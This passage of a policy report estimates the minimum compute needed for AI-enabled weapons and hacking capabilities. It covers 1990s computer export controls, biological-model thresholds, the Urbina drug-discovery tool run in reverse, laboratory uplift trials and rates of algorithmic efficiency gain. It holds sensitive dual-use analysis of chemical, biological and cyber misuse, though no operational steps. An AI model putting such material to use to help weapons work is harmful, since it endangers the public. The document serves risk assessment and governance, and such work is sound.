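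A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS could therefore work in 1995, but not for long. Goodman and colleagues expected computers of about 7,500 MTOPS to become uncontrollable by late 1996 or 1997, and computers of 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. By their forecast, computers fast enough for the first group of applications would be uncontrollable within about two years, and those fast enough for the second group by 2000.

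The weakest part of the analysis was the estimate of what each application needed. The study drew on records of about 700 Defense Department applications, but most listed the computers that people were using or wanted. To find the minimum, the researchers had to ask engineers for the least computing power that would be enough to run their programs. Engineers rarely thought about their work in this way, and the study's three-month schedule left time for only a few interviews. The answers for military aircraft show how much the question mattered:

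| Project | Computer used (MTOPS) | Least that engineers thought would do (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| A competing design for the stealth bomber program | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate for the Joint Advanced Strike Technology program | 4,864 | 3,485 |

An estimate of the F-117A's computing requirement based on the computer its designers used would have been more than 200 times too high, although the same method would have been exactly right for the bomber design.

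MTOPS measures speed, so a country with a slower computer can often do the same work by running it for longer. A calculation that took an hour on the F-117A team's computer would take about ten days on the slowest one its engineers considered adequate. A limit on speed prevents the work only if the calculation won't run on a slower machine at all or would take too long to be practical. Goodman and colleagues thought this was true of some simulations for aircraft like the F-22. For stealth aircraft in general, they considered advanced materials a bigger obstacle than computing.

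### Nuclear weapons

Designing nuclear weapons has never required enormous computing power, according to Goodman and colleagues. The designers of the first weapons used mechanical calculators, and a personal computer in 1995 was far more powerful than anything they had. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, which was already well below the level that governments could control.

Designers also needed data from nuclear tests for their programs, because they couldn't calculate everything from basic physics. Goodman and colleagues judged that without such data, probably no computer available in 1995 would have been enough to design advanced weapons.

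The computing requirement is tiny by current standards. A 1,500 MTOPS computer running for a year performs about 5 × 10^16 operations. A single H100 can do that many in less than half an hour, even at the high numerical precision that engineering simulations often use, where it runs much more slowly than at the precision used to train AI. The two computers' speeds are measured differently, but the difference is far too small to affect the conclusion.

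A 1998 Department of Energy study, summarized in *Export Controls* (1998) by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also found that test data mattered more than computers. A country starting a nuclear program could probably produce only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate. India and Pakistan might be able to make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had just carried out tests. China had the most to gain from faster computers, especially if a treaty banned testing. Russia had less to gain because it had so much testing experience.

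Government departments disagreed about what this meant for the controls. Commerce told GAO that computers weren't a "choke point" for military production, while the Defense Department called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare. Both can be true, because faster computers can improve a weapons program that would succeed without them. A minimum compute requirement exists only if the program would fail without the computers, and Defense's statements didn't establish that. GAO's main criticism was that, outside nuclear weapons, officials hadn't determined which countries could use which computers for what purposes.

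### What became of the controls

President Clinton's new export rules, announced in October 1995, drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*. From 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while military buyers needed a license for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

The export controls were hard to enforce. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), Russia reportedly evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons site. Getting them moved to a civilian computing center took two years of negotiation. Buyers could also link several permitted computers to get more computing power.

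The limit also had to keep rising. By March 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit, which is a doubling about every 15 months. In 2004 most new desktop computers had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a license under the 1996 rules.

In 1998 Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control published a second study, by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that export controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Plenty of military work used fast computers, but it was increasingly hard to find work that was extremely important, likely to interest an unfriendly country and impossible to do well on computers that anyone could buy. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls, but an act of Congress kept them in place.

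These controls applied to computers that human designers used for simulation. An AI that does part of the designers' own work could need far more compute, because developers have to train it first.

### Specialized models and their legal limit

Two types of AI model could help with chemical or biological weapons. General language models can explain published research, plan experiments and help solve problems. Specialized models learn from biological or chemical data, such as protein and DNA sequences, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. In a 2023 paper, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while biological design tools mainly increase the harm that experts could cause.

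The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, calls the order the first actual example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

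The order didn't explain how officials had chosen 10^23. They probably set a separate limit because specialized models are much smaller than general ones, so a limit of 10^26 would have missed all of them. In 2023, the largest biological models used close to 10^23. That much compute costs about $110,000 on H100 chips running at half their rated speed, at $2 per chip-hour, which many university laboratories and companies could afford.

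Developers soon went well past the limit. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, reported using about 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024. The nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, in 2025 after training it on 9.3 trillion tokens. The training formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the limit but less than a quarter of the estimate for the open language model DeepSeek V4-Pro. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out data on viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. Training compute alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Evo 2 is, since a model trained with less compute on more sensitive data could be more dangerous.

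Useful biological models can also be trained with far less compute than the limit. Training AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that transformed protein structure prediction in 2020, took a few times 10^21 FLOP, which would cost several thousand dollars at the same rental price.

The distinction between general and specialized models is also becoming less clear. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Claude is a general model, so the biological threshold wouldn't apply to it. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would put them below the general threshold. He gave no figures for individual models. A rule with these two thresholds could therefore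 miss a general model that does the work of a specialized one.

### A drug-discovery tool used in reverse

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a narrow tool can be dangerous with very little compute. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoided toxic molecules, but for a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers had it look for them instead.

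The software took less than six hours on one of the company's servers to propose about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than the known weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

The run can't have used much compute. Even eight H100s at full speed, probably more than the company had, would perform less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP in six hours, which is less than 1/500 of the executive order's limit for biological models. This estimate excludes the compute used to train the software, but models of this kind are small.

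The experiment shows that almost any organization could afford the compute for this type of search. Nobody knows whether the new molecules would have worked as weapons, because predicted toxicity can be wrong, and a molecule may be impossible to make, store or use. The results included known weapons, which confirms that the software was searching in the right area. But some attackers would gain little from the search, because somebody who could make a chemical weapon could choose one that already exists.

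### The case that compute isn't the main limit

Besides a design, a weapon builder needs materials, equipment, practical skill and tests to find out whether the design works. If one of these is missing, more compute may not help.

The same applies to how long a project takes. Suppose design takes a fraction p of the time and AI makes it s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

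1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If design takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole project is only about 1.25 times faster. Even instant design would not improve on that, so past a certain point, adding compute to the design stage makes almost no difference.

In Anthropic's protein project, for example, researchers screened Claude's 318,000 designs and sent 211 of them, about one in 1,500, to a laboratory. Of those, 17 bound to their target as well as required. Generating ten times as many designs would take about ten times as much running compute, but it would help only if the screening could pick out better ones to test.

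According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly found that researchers used AI a great deal but that it helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

The main physical obstacle to building nuclear weapons is obtaining the nuclear material, which governments and international inspectors monitor closely. Advanced conventional weapons require specialized materials and manufacturing. Biological weapons depend less on large factories, so expertise is a larger part of the barrier, and AI could have a greater effect.

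### How AI could weaken the physical limits

Compute can replace some tests, but only as far as its predictions are accurate, and their accuracy depends partly on data from earlier experiments. In the protein project, about 8% of the designs that reached the laboratory succeeded. If better screening doubled that rate, researchers would need half as many tests for each success. In the 1990s, China could have used simulation to replace some nuclear tests because it already had test data, which a new nuclear state would have lacked.

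Models can also advise a builder who describes a problem or sends a picture. Much practical skill consists of noticing that something has gone wrong, working out why and deciding what to try next, and a model can help with this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory.

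Automated laboratories could shorten the cycle of design and testing. Robots can run many experiments at once and send the results to a model, which chooses the next set. In the formula above, this speeds up the part of the project that AI design doesn't. If testing takes the other four-fifths of the time and automation makes it four times faster, the overall speedup in the earlier example rises from 1.25 times to about 5 times. But robots don't make controlled materials easier to get, and a laboratory that runs experiments for others can check what its customers order.

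An automated laboratory also needs a model that can decide which experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this skill for Gamow Labs, using 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Each model saw the records the scientists had at the time and had to commit to a next step. The researchers scored its choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the scientists had decided.

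GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three models met between 18% and 30%. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it. The scores may understate their ability, because models lost points for reasonable choices that differed from the scientists' and had only one attempt per task. Still, the results suggest that the best models of September 2026 couldn't yet reliably direct a laboratory by themselves.

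### Trials of AI help in laboratory work

Controlled trials are the most direct way to measure whether AI advice can replace practical skill. The largest is the 153-participant trial that CSIS cited as finding no significant effect. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

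The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions or training on the equipment. Their five tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Assessors judged the results without knowing which participants had used AI.

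| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and they got further through most of the work. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

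Five people completed the core tasks without AI and four with it, too few for the trial to detect even a large effect on completion. If ten had succeeded with AI, twice as many as without it, the difference still wouldn't have been statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't enable most novices to complete the core tasks, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

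A later analysis suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem, as well as a lack of laboratory practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely at a computer.

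The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of the 56 completed the task. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41%. Dividing by all 56 gives 21%, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

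People who made the right choice may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others wouldn't necessarily have succeeded 41% of the time with good advice. But the models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. The newer models also answered poorly written questions better. A similar trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect, although better advice in a test doesn't guarantee that novices can follow it.

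AI has made a much bigger difference in work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, although novices with and without access scored similarly on one set of long written questions about virology. The AISI study in which nonexperts had almost five times the odds of writing a feasible protocol falls between computer work and laboratory work, because AISI checked the protocols in a real laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI.

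These trials don't give an upper bound on the training compute needed for useful advice, because the companies haven't disclosed how much they used to train the models. The compute needed to run them is easier to estimate. Participants in Active Site's trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. If each prompt took 5,000 tokens on a model with 40 billion active parameters, eight weeks of advice would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the compute used in one full 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network attack.

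### Where a minimum could matter

The known-methods minimum differs greatly between types of weapons work, and so does the chance that it would stop anyone.

| Work | Is compute likely to be an obstacle? | Other main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear design | No | Nuclear material |
| Advanced nuclear design | Not for a state with a modern computing cluster | Test data, nuclear material |
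| Searching for toxic molecules with a narrow tool | No | Making and testing them |
| Advising someone who wants to make a known weapon | Only for an actor who has to train the model | Materials, equipment, practical skill |
| Developing new weapons with AI in place of a large research team | Probably | Laboratories, tests, data, manufacturing |

For the first three, the capability is already within reach of anyone who has the necessary materials, data and equipment. Forecasters would therefore learn little from the price of compute and would do better to track access to those inputs.

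Advice is different because it depends on general language models, which take far more compute to train. Training one from scratch might cost a group millions of dollars. But on Epoch AI's general index, open models are only about four months behind closed ones. If that also holds for biology, people can already download models about as good as the closed ones of mid-2026. The lag was longer for hacking, so it could be longer for biology too, especially if developers remove sensitive material from the training data. Either way, when such advice becomes widely available depends more on what developers release than on when a small group could afford to train a model.

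Weapons design is most likely to need a meaningful minimum of compute if AI is to replace a large team of weapons researchers. The AI would have to plan a long project, choose experiments well and learn from failures, and LabBench suggests that current models are still weak at part of this. Training such a model might take as much compute as the largest training runs at the time. Running it could also take a lot of compute, because a project that would occupy hundreds of researchers for years might need many copies working continuously.

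No AI has designed a new weapon, so there is no known upper bound on the compute required. The need for physical testing currently limits how much an actor could gain from having enough compute. If better simulation and automated laboratories reduce that need, compute would matter more in determining which actors can develop new weapons.

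## How the compute requirement falls over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so any estimate of a minimum goes out of date. Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP of training compute today, and algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a unit of training compute buys, improves r-fold each year. After t years, the capability takes:

C0 / r^t

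The time needed for the requirement to fall from C0 to a smaller amount C1 is therefore:

t = ln(C0 / C1) / ln r

Training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $33 million on H100s running at half their rated speed, at $2 per chip-hour. Training one with 10^22 FLOP costs about $11,000. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of r each year, this 3,000-fold reduction takes about 7.3 years if r is 3, 4.5 years if r is 6 and 2 years if r is 60. Published estimates of r span this whole range, partly because they measure different things.

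### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from standard collections. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more as methods improve:

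effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if the parameters needed for a given accuracy fall by a factor of e^a each year and the tokens by e^b, the compute needed falls by e^(a + b). "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that it halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The interval corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year.

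The estimate covers only the main training run, not later reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any time, which is clearly false. Ho acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this could be a devastating problem, because one critic had argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold a year by measuring performance on a wide range of tasks instead of text prediction. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores. They then related capability to training compute:

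capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability improves with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The estimated value of k is 0.168, and b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among the leading models. To match one year's rise in b through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times, as much compute.

k is the least certain part, because it is estimated from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The two older generations gave rates of improvement of four- and fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold. Its k was lower, meaning extra compute added less capability, so better methods had to account for more of the progress. Across the three generations, plausible rates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

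The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also led the work on its draft treaty. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate trend line for each of several scores. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

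A few unusual models can greatly change these lines. One line, based on six models released within seven months, fell 30,000-fold a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released a model at the same level that had probably taken far less, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without this line, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold a year.

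Scher expected the compute requirement to fall about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold. A critic who considered his method unreliable still forecast a fall of nearly 13-fold over the following year, so they disagreed more about the quality of the evidence than about the rate. Some of the fall may also reflect a shift of compute from training models to running them, because many newer models reach their scores by working longer on each problem.

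Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. These developers can train on the older model's outputs and copy published methods, and they already know the result is possible. A catch-up rate is therefore better for estimating when a capability will be widely available, while a lower rate that excludes distilled models, such as the sixfold one, is probably better for estimating when it will first appear.

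### Gains that depend on scale and data

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. Most of the innovations improved training efficiency less than twofold, and the smaller ones combined improved it less than tenfold.

A much larger gain came from replacing the LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, with the transformer, the design that most language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated that, at that scale, all the innovations since 2012 had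 made training 3,360 times more efficient, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

By contrast, they estimated that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. If efficiency gains are smaller at smaller scales, a capability's compute requirement should fall more slowly as it shrinks. Suppose it falls sixfold a year until it reaches 10^24 FLOP and threefold a year after that. Going from 3 × 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP then takes about 6.1 years, instead of 4.5 years at a constant sixfold rate.

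Measuring progress against an old design can also mislead forecasters. If developers trained larger and larger transformers without improving the design, the transformers' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year. A forecaster who projected that growth would expect reductions in compute that current developers can't get.

The study's main weakness is that its largest experiments used only around 10^18 FLOP, so its results for 2023 models depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments also didn't cover reinforcement learning or better training data, which may have caused much of the recent progress.

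Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the gains to data. Developers have moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want their own models to do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this on a small scale by comparing model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data explained most of the improvement in their tests, though they warned against concluding that the work on models had hardly mattered. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which the efficiency of most older web datasets differed by less than a factor of three, which is too little to explain a gain of thousands of times unless newer data is much better.

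The table shows how much the choice of estimate affects the 3,000-fold example.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Years from 3 × 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Model design and training methods, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1-fold | 10.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction after the main training run | About 3-fold | 7.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, without distilled models | About 6-fold | 4.5 |
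| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | About 10-fold | 3.5 |
| Scher, median | Catching up with an existing model | 16-fold | 2.9 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catching up with an existing model | About 60-fold | 2.0 |

Ho gave an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold for his best guess, which implies that the fall would take about 2 to 12 years.

Some estimates agree more closely, but this isn't always strong evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources gave halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One was Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, another was an informal guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third was based on the price of running models, not the compute used to train them.

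### Whether the average applies to hacking or weapons design

None of these estimates is specific to hacking or weapons design. The benchmarks behind the sixfold figure lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make the compute requirement appear to fall faster than it does for real work.

How much compute better algorithms seem to save also depends on the difficulty of the test, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes for image recognition. Older designs can reach the required score on an easy test with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. They might need an enormous amount on a hard test, which makes better algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress. The requirement for narrow hacking exercises could therefore fall at a very different rate from the requirement for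 a complete attack on a well-secured network.

Open-weight models have matched closed ones at hacking after a delay of several months. To estimate how fast the compute requirement falls, we also need to know how much training compute each model used. If an open model matched a closed one six months later with half the training compute, the requirement fell at least fourfold a year, or at least 100-fold if it used a tenth. Closed developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

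The compute needed for hacking could fall unusually quickly because developers can automatically score a model's practice attempts. But open models take longer to catch up at hacking than on general benchmarks, which suggests that hacking ability may be harder to copy.

For weapons, the rate probably depends on the type of work. The compute needed for a language model that gives advice may fall at about the general rate, but there is less reason to expect this for engineers' simulation programs. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a study of software for linear programming, a mathematical method used in planning and scheduling. Better algorithms made this software only nine times faster over about two decades, or roughly 12% a year. If weapons simulation improves at a similar pace, its compute requirement will fall much more slowly than that of language models.

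### Distillation and smaller models

In distillation, a developer can train the new model on text that the stronger model has written, or train it to match the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they show which other tokens were almost as likely. Customers of a closed model can usually collect its text but not its full probabilities.

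According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original model's performance while using about 3% of its training compute. This 33-fold saving equals about two years of progress at sixfold a year. But a developer can't get this saving until someone has trained the stronger model.

Compression, such as storing each parameter with fewer bits, often makes a finished model cheaper to run, but it can't reduce the compute already used to train the model.

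Puri used benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models to measure how quickly small models were improving. At each date, he took all the models that exceeded a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average score of 35% on six benchmarks, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

When the parameter count falls tenfold, training compute may fall by less, because developers often train smaller models on more text. A model with a tenth of the parameters but three times as many training tokens takes about 30% as much compute to train. The compute and memory needed to run it fall by close to a factor of ten. The imaginary model with 30 billion parameters would shrink from 60 gigabytes to 6, which would fit on many ordinary laptops.

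The finding may not apply to the most dangerous abilities, because a score of 35% was well below the leaderboard's highest score of 52%. Puri also warns that many people suspect developers of fitting their models to these benchmarks, so a small model with a high score may be less useful than it looks.

### Who benefits from better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with an existing capability. The performance effect is that each actor can train a more capable model with the same budget. The efficiency gains come from both cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which have contributed to large savings. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in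 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Better algorithms alone can produce both effects. Suppose a large company can use 10^26 FLOP for a training run, a smaller firm 10^24 and a hobbyist 10^22, and that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. If the company reaches a new capability using all its compute, the smaller firm can match that capability about 2.6 years later and the hobbyist about 5.1 years later. By the time the smaller firm matches it, the company can do as much with 10^26 FLOP as it could have done with 10^28 at the start. The company stays ahead because it still has 100 times as much compute as the smaller firm.

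The rate of improvement affects the delay but not this ratio. The smaller firm would be 4.2 years behind if the improvement is threefold a year, and 1.1 years behind if it is 60-fold. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this delay the critical period, because governments and developers can use it to prepare. Faster progress gives them less time, even if the ratio stays the same.

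Some evidence supports the performance effect. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better methods would raise the best models' capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if training compute were held constant. Actual progress was about 0.55 points a year, so better methods could account for more than half of it.

Pilz and colleagues argue that large investors can keep their performance advantage while their older capabilities spread to others. Their basic model assumes that each actor's budget stays the same, that all actors have access to the same methods, and that each can use only AI models it has trained itself. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions is fully realistic.

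In some ways, the leaders are in a stronger position than the model implies. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their best methods secret. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new methods also save the most compute in the largest training runs. But distillation, stolen parameters and open releases help smaller actors. In hacking, open models have been months behind closed ones, rather than years as in the example, so budgets alone are a poor way to predict how long a lead will last.

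The leaders' advantage also shrinks when there is little room left for improvement. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which were more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s. Further progress made little difference to their usefulness, so others could catch up. Similarly, once a model can reliably break into a particular target, such as a hospital's network, an attacker gains little by using a better one.

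The leaders' advantage protects that hospital only if defenders use the better models to find and fix its weaknesses first. Better models may not be enough to defend against every threat. A developer with the best biological model might be unable to find a treatment for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues may well be right that leaders will stay ahead, but an old capability can still become more dangerous as more people get it.

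### What could slow the fall

A constant rate of improvement can't continue forever. If the requirement fell sixfold every year, it would drop from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a single operation in about 33 years. Nobody knows where the fall will stop, and the theoretical minimum for training could be tiny.

Current training methods set a more practical floor on compute, because they use about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token. If a capability needed at least a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, for example, training would take at least 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A different method might avoid this floor. Physical limits on chips affect the price and speed of each operation, not the number of operations a method needs.

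A shortage of useful data could slow progress much sooner. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the argument that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. That conclusion is more convincing for hacking than for weapons design, because models can generate their own practice data in simulated networks, while weapons designers often need data from physical tests.

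Progress in algorithms may also depend on having more compute. If the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs, a shortage of chips or electricity would reduce the gains from existing methods and make new ones harder to recognize. Gundlach and colleagues note that an influential set of scaling laws from 2020 recommended the wrong balance between parameters and data, partly because the laws were based on small models.

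AI could instead make the requirement fall faster by taking over more of the research. Epoch AI explains that AI systems that improve their own methods could make progress faster and faster if efficiency more than doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Some estimates of the improvement are above this threshold and others are below it. Ho thinks the need for larger training runs would probably limit the acceleration, but he doesn't rule out a very rapid one.

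### Limits on research

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how well this might have worked in the past. Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, identified 36 innovations that contributed to the main training runs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original researchers had published enough information about an innovation, he estimated the total compute their experiments used and the speed of their hardware.

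About half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit of either the total compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or hardware equivalent to eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at half speed could perform in less than three hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, usually because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although some required many chips to test.

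How much a limit slows progress depends on which innovations it blocks, because a few innovations produced most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' results. Blocking half of all innovations therefore won't necessarily halve the rate of progress. The most important innovation, the transformer, would have been possible under both of Barnett's limits.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method works at scale, so compute limits might have slowed researchers more than Barnett estimated. But researchers facing a limit would have used their compute more carefully, so some of the innovations counted as blocked might still have been possible. The figures also exclude secret methods and reinforcement learning.

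The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, it rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, by 2028 the typical innovation in this group will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the typical hardware used across all innovations will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A limit on compute well below those levels might then have a larger effect than it would have in the past.

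*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers what could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided to. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, because governments couldn't make researchers everywhere forget a better training method. By comparison, they could repair a failed monitoring system and might, with difficulty, find chips they had lost track of.

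As the compute requirement falls, governments could lower the legal limit on training compute and monitor smaller groups of chips. Enforcement would then become more expensive and intrusive. Barnett thinks it would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

He therefore argues that governments would probably have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. How long a limit on computing power alone would last depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24. Developers could reach the capability legally after about 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, but after less than seven months if it improved 60-fold a year.

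Restrictions on research would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests that governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which might be practical while few people can advance the most capable models. But some researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and states might hide their own programs. If AI systems could do the research, tracking human researchers would be much less effective.

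## Dating a threshold from compute trends

A forecast combines the falling compute requirement with the compute an actor can afford, which grows as chips get cheaper and budgets get bigger. If a forecaster plots both over time, the curves meet on the date when the actor can first afford to train the model.

### Finding where the curves meet

The forecaster first chooses a capability, such as breaking into a well-secured company network, and an actor, such as a criminal group that can spend about $110,000 on computing.

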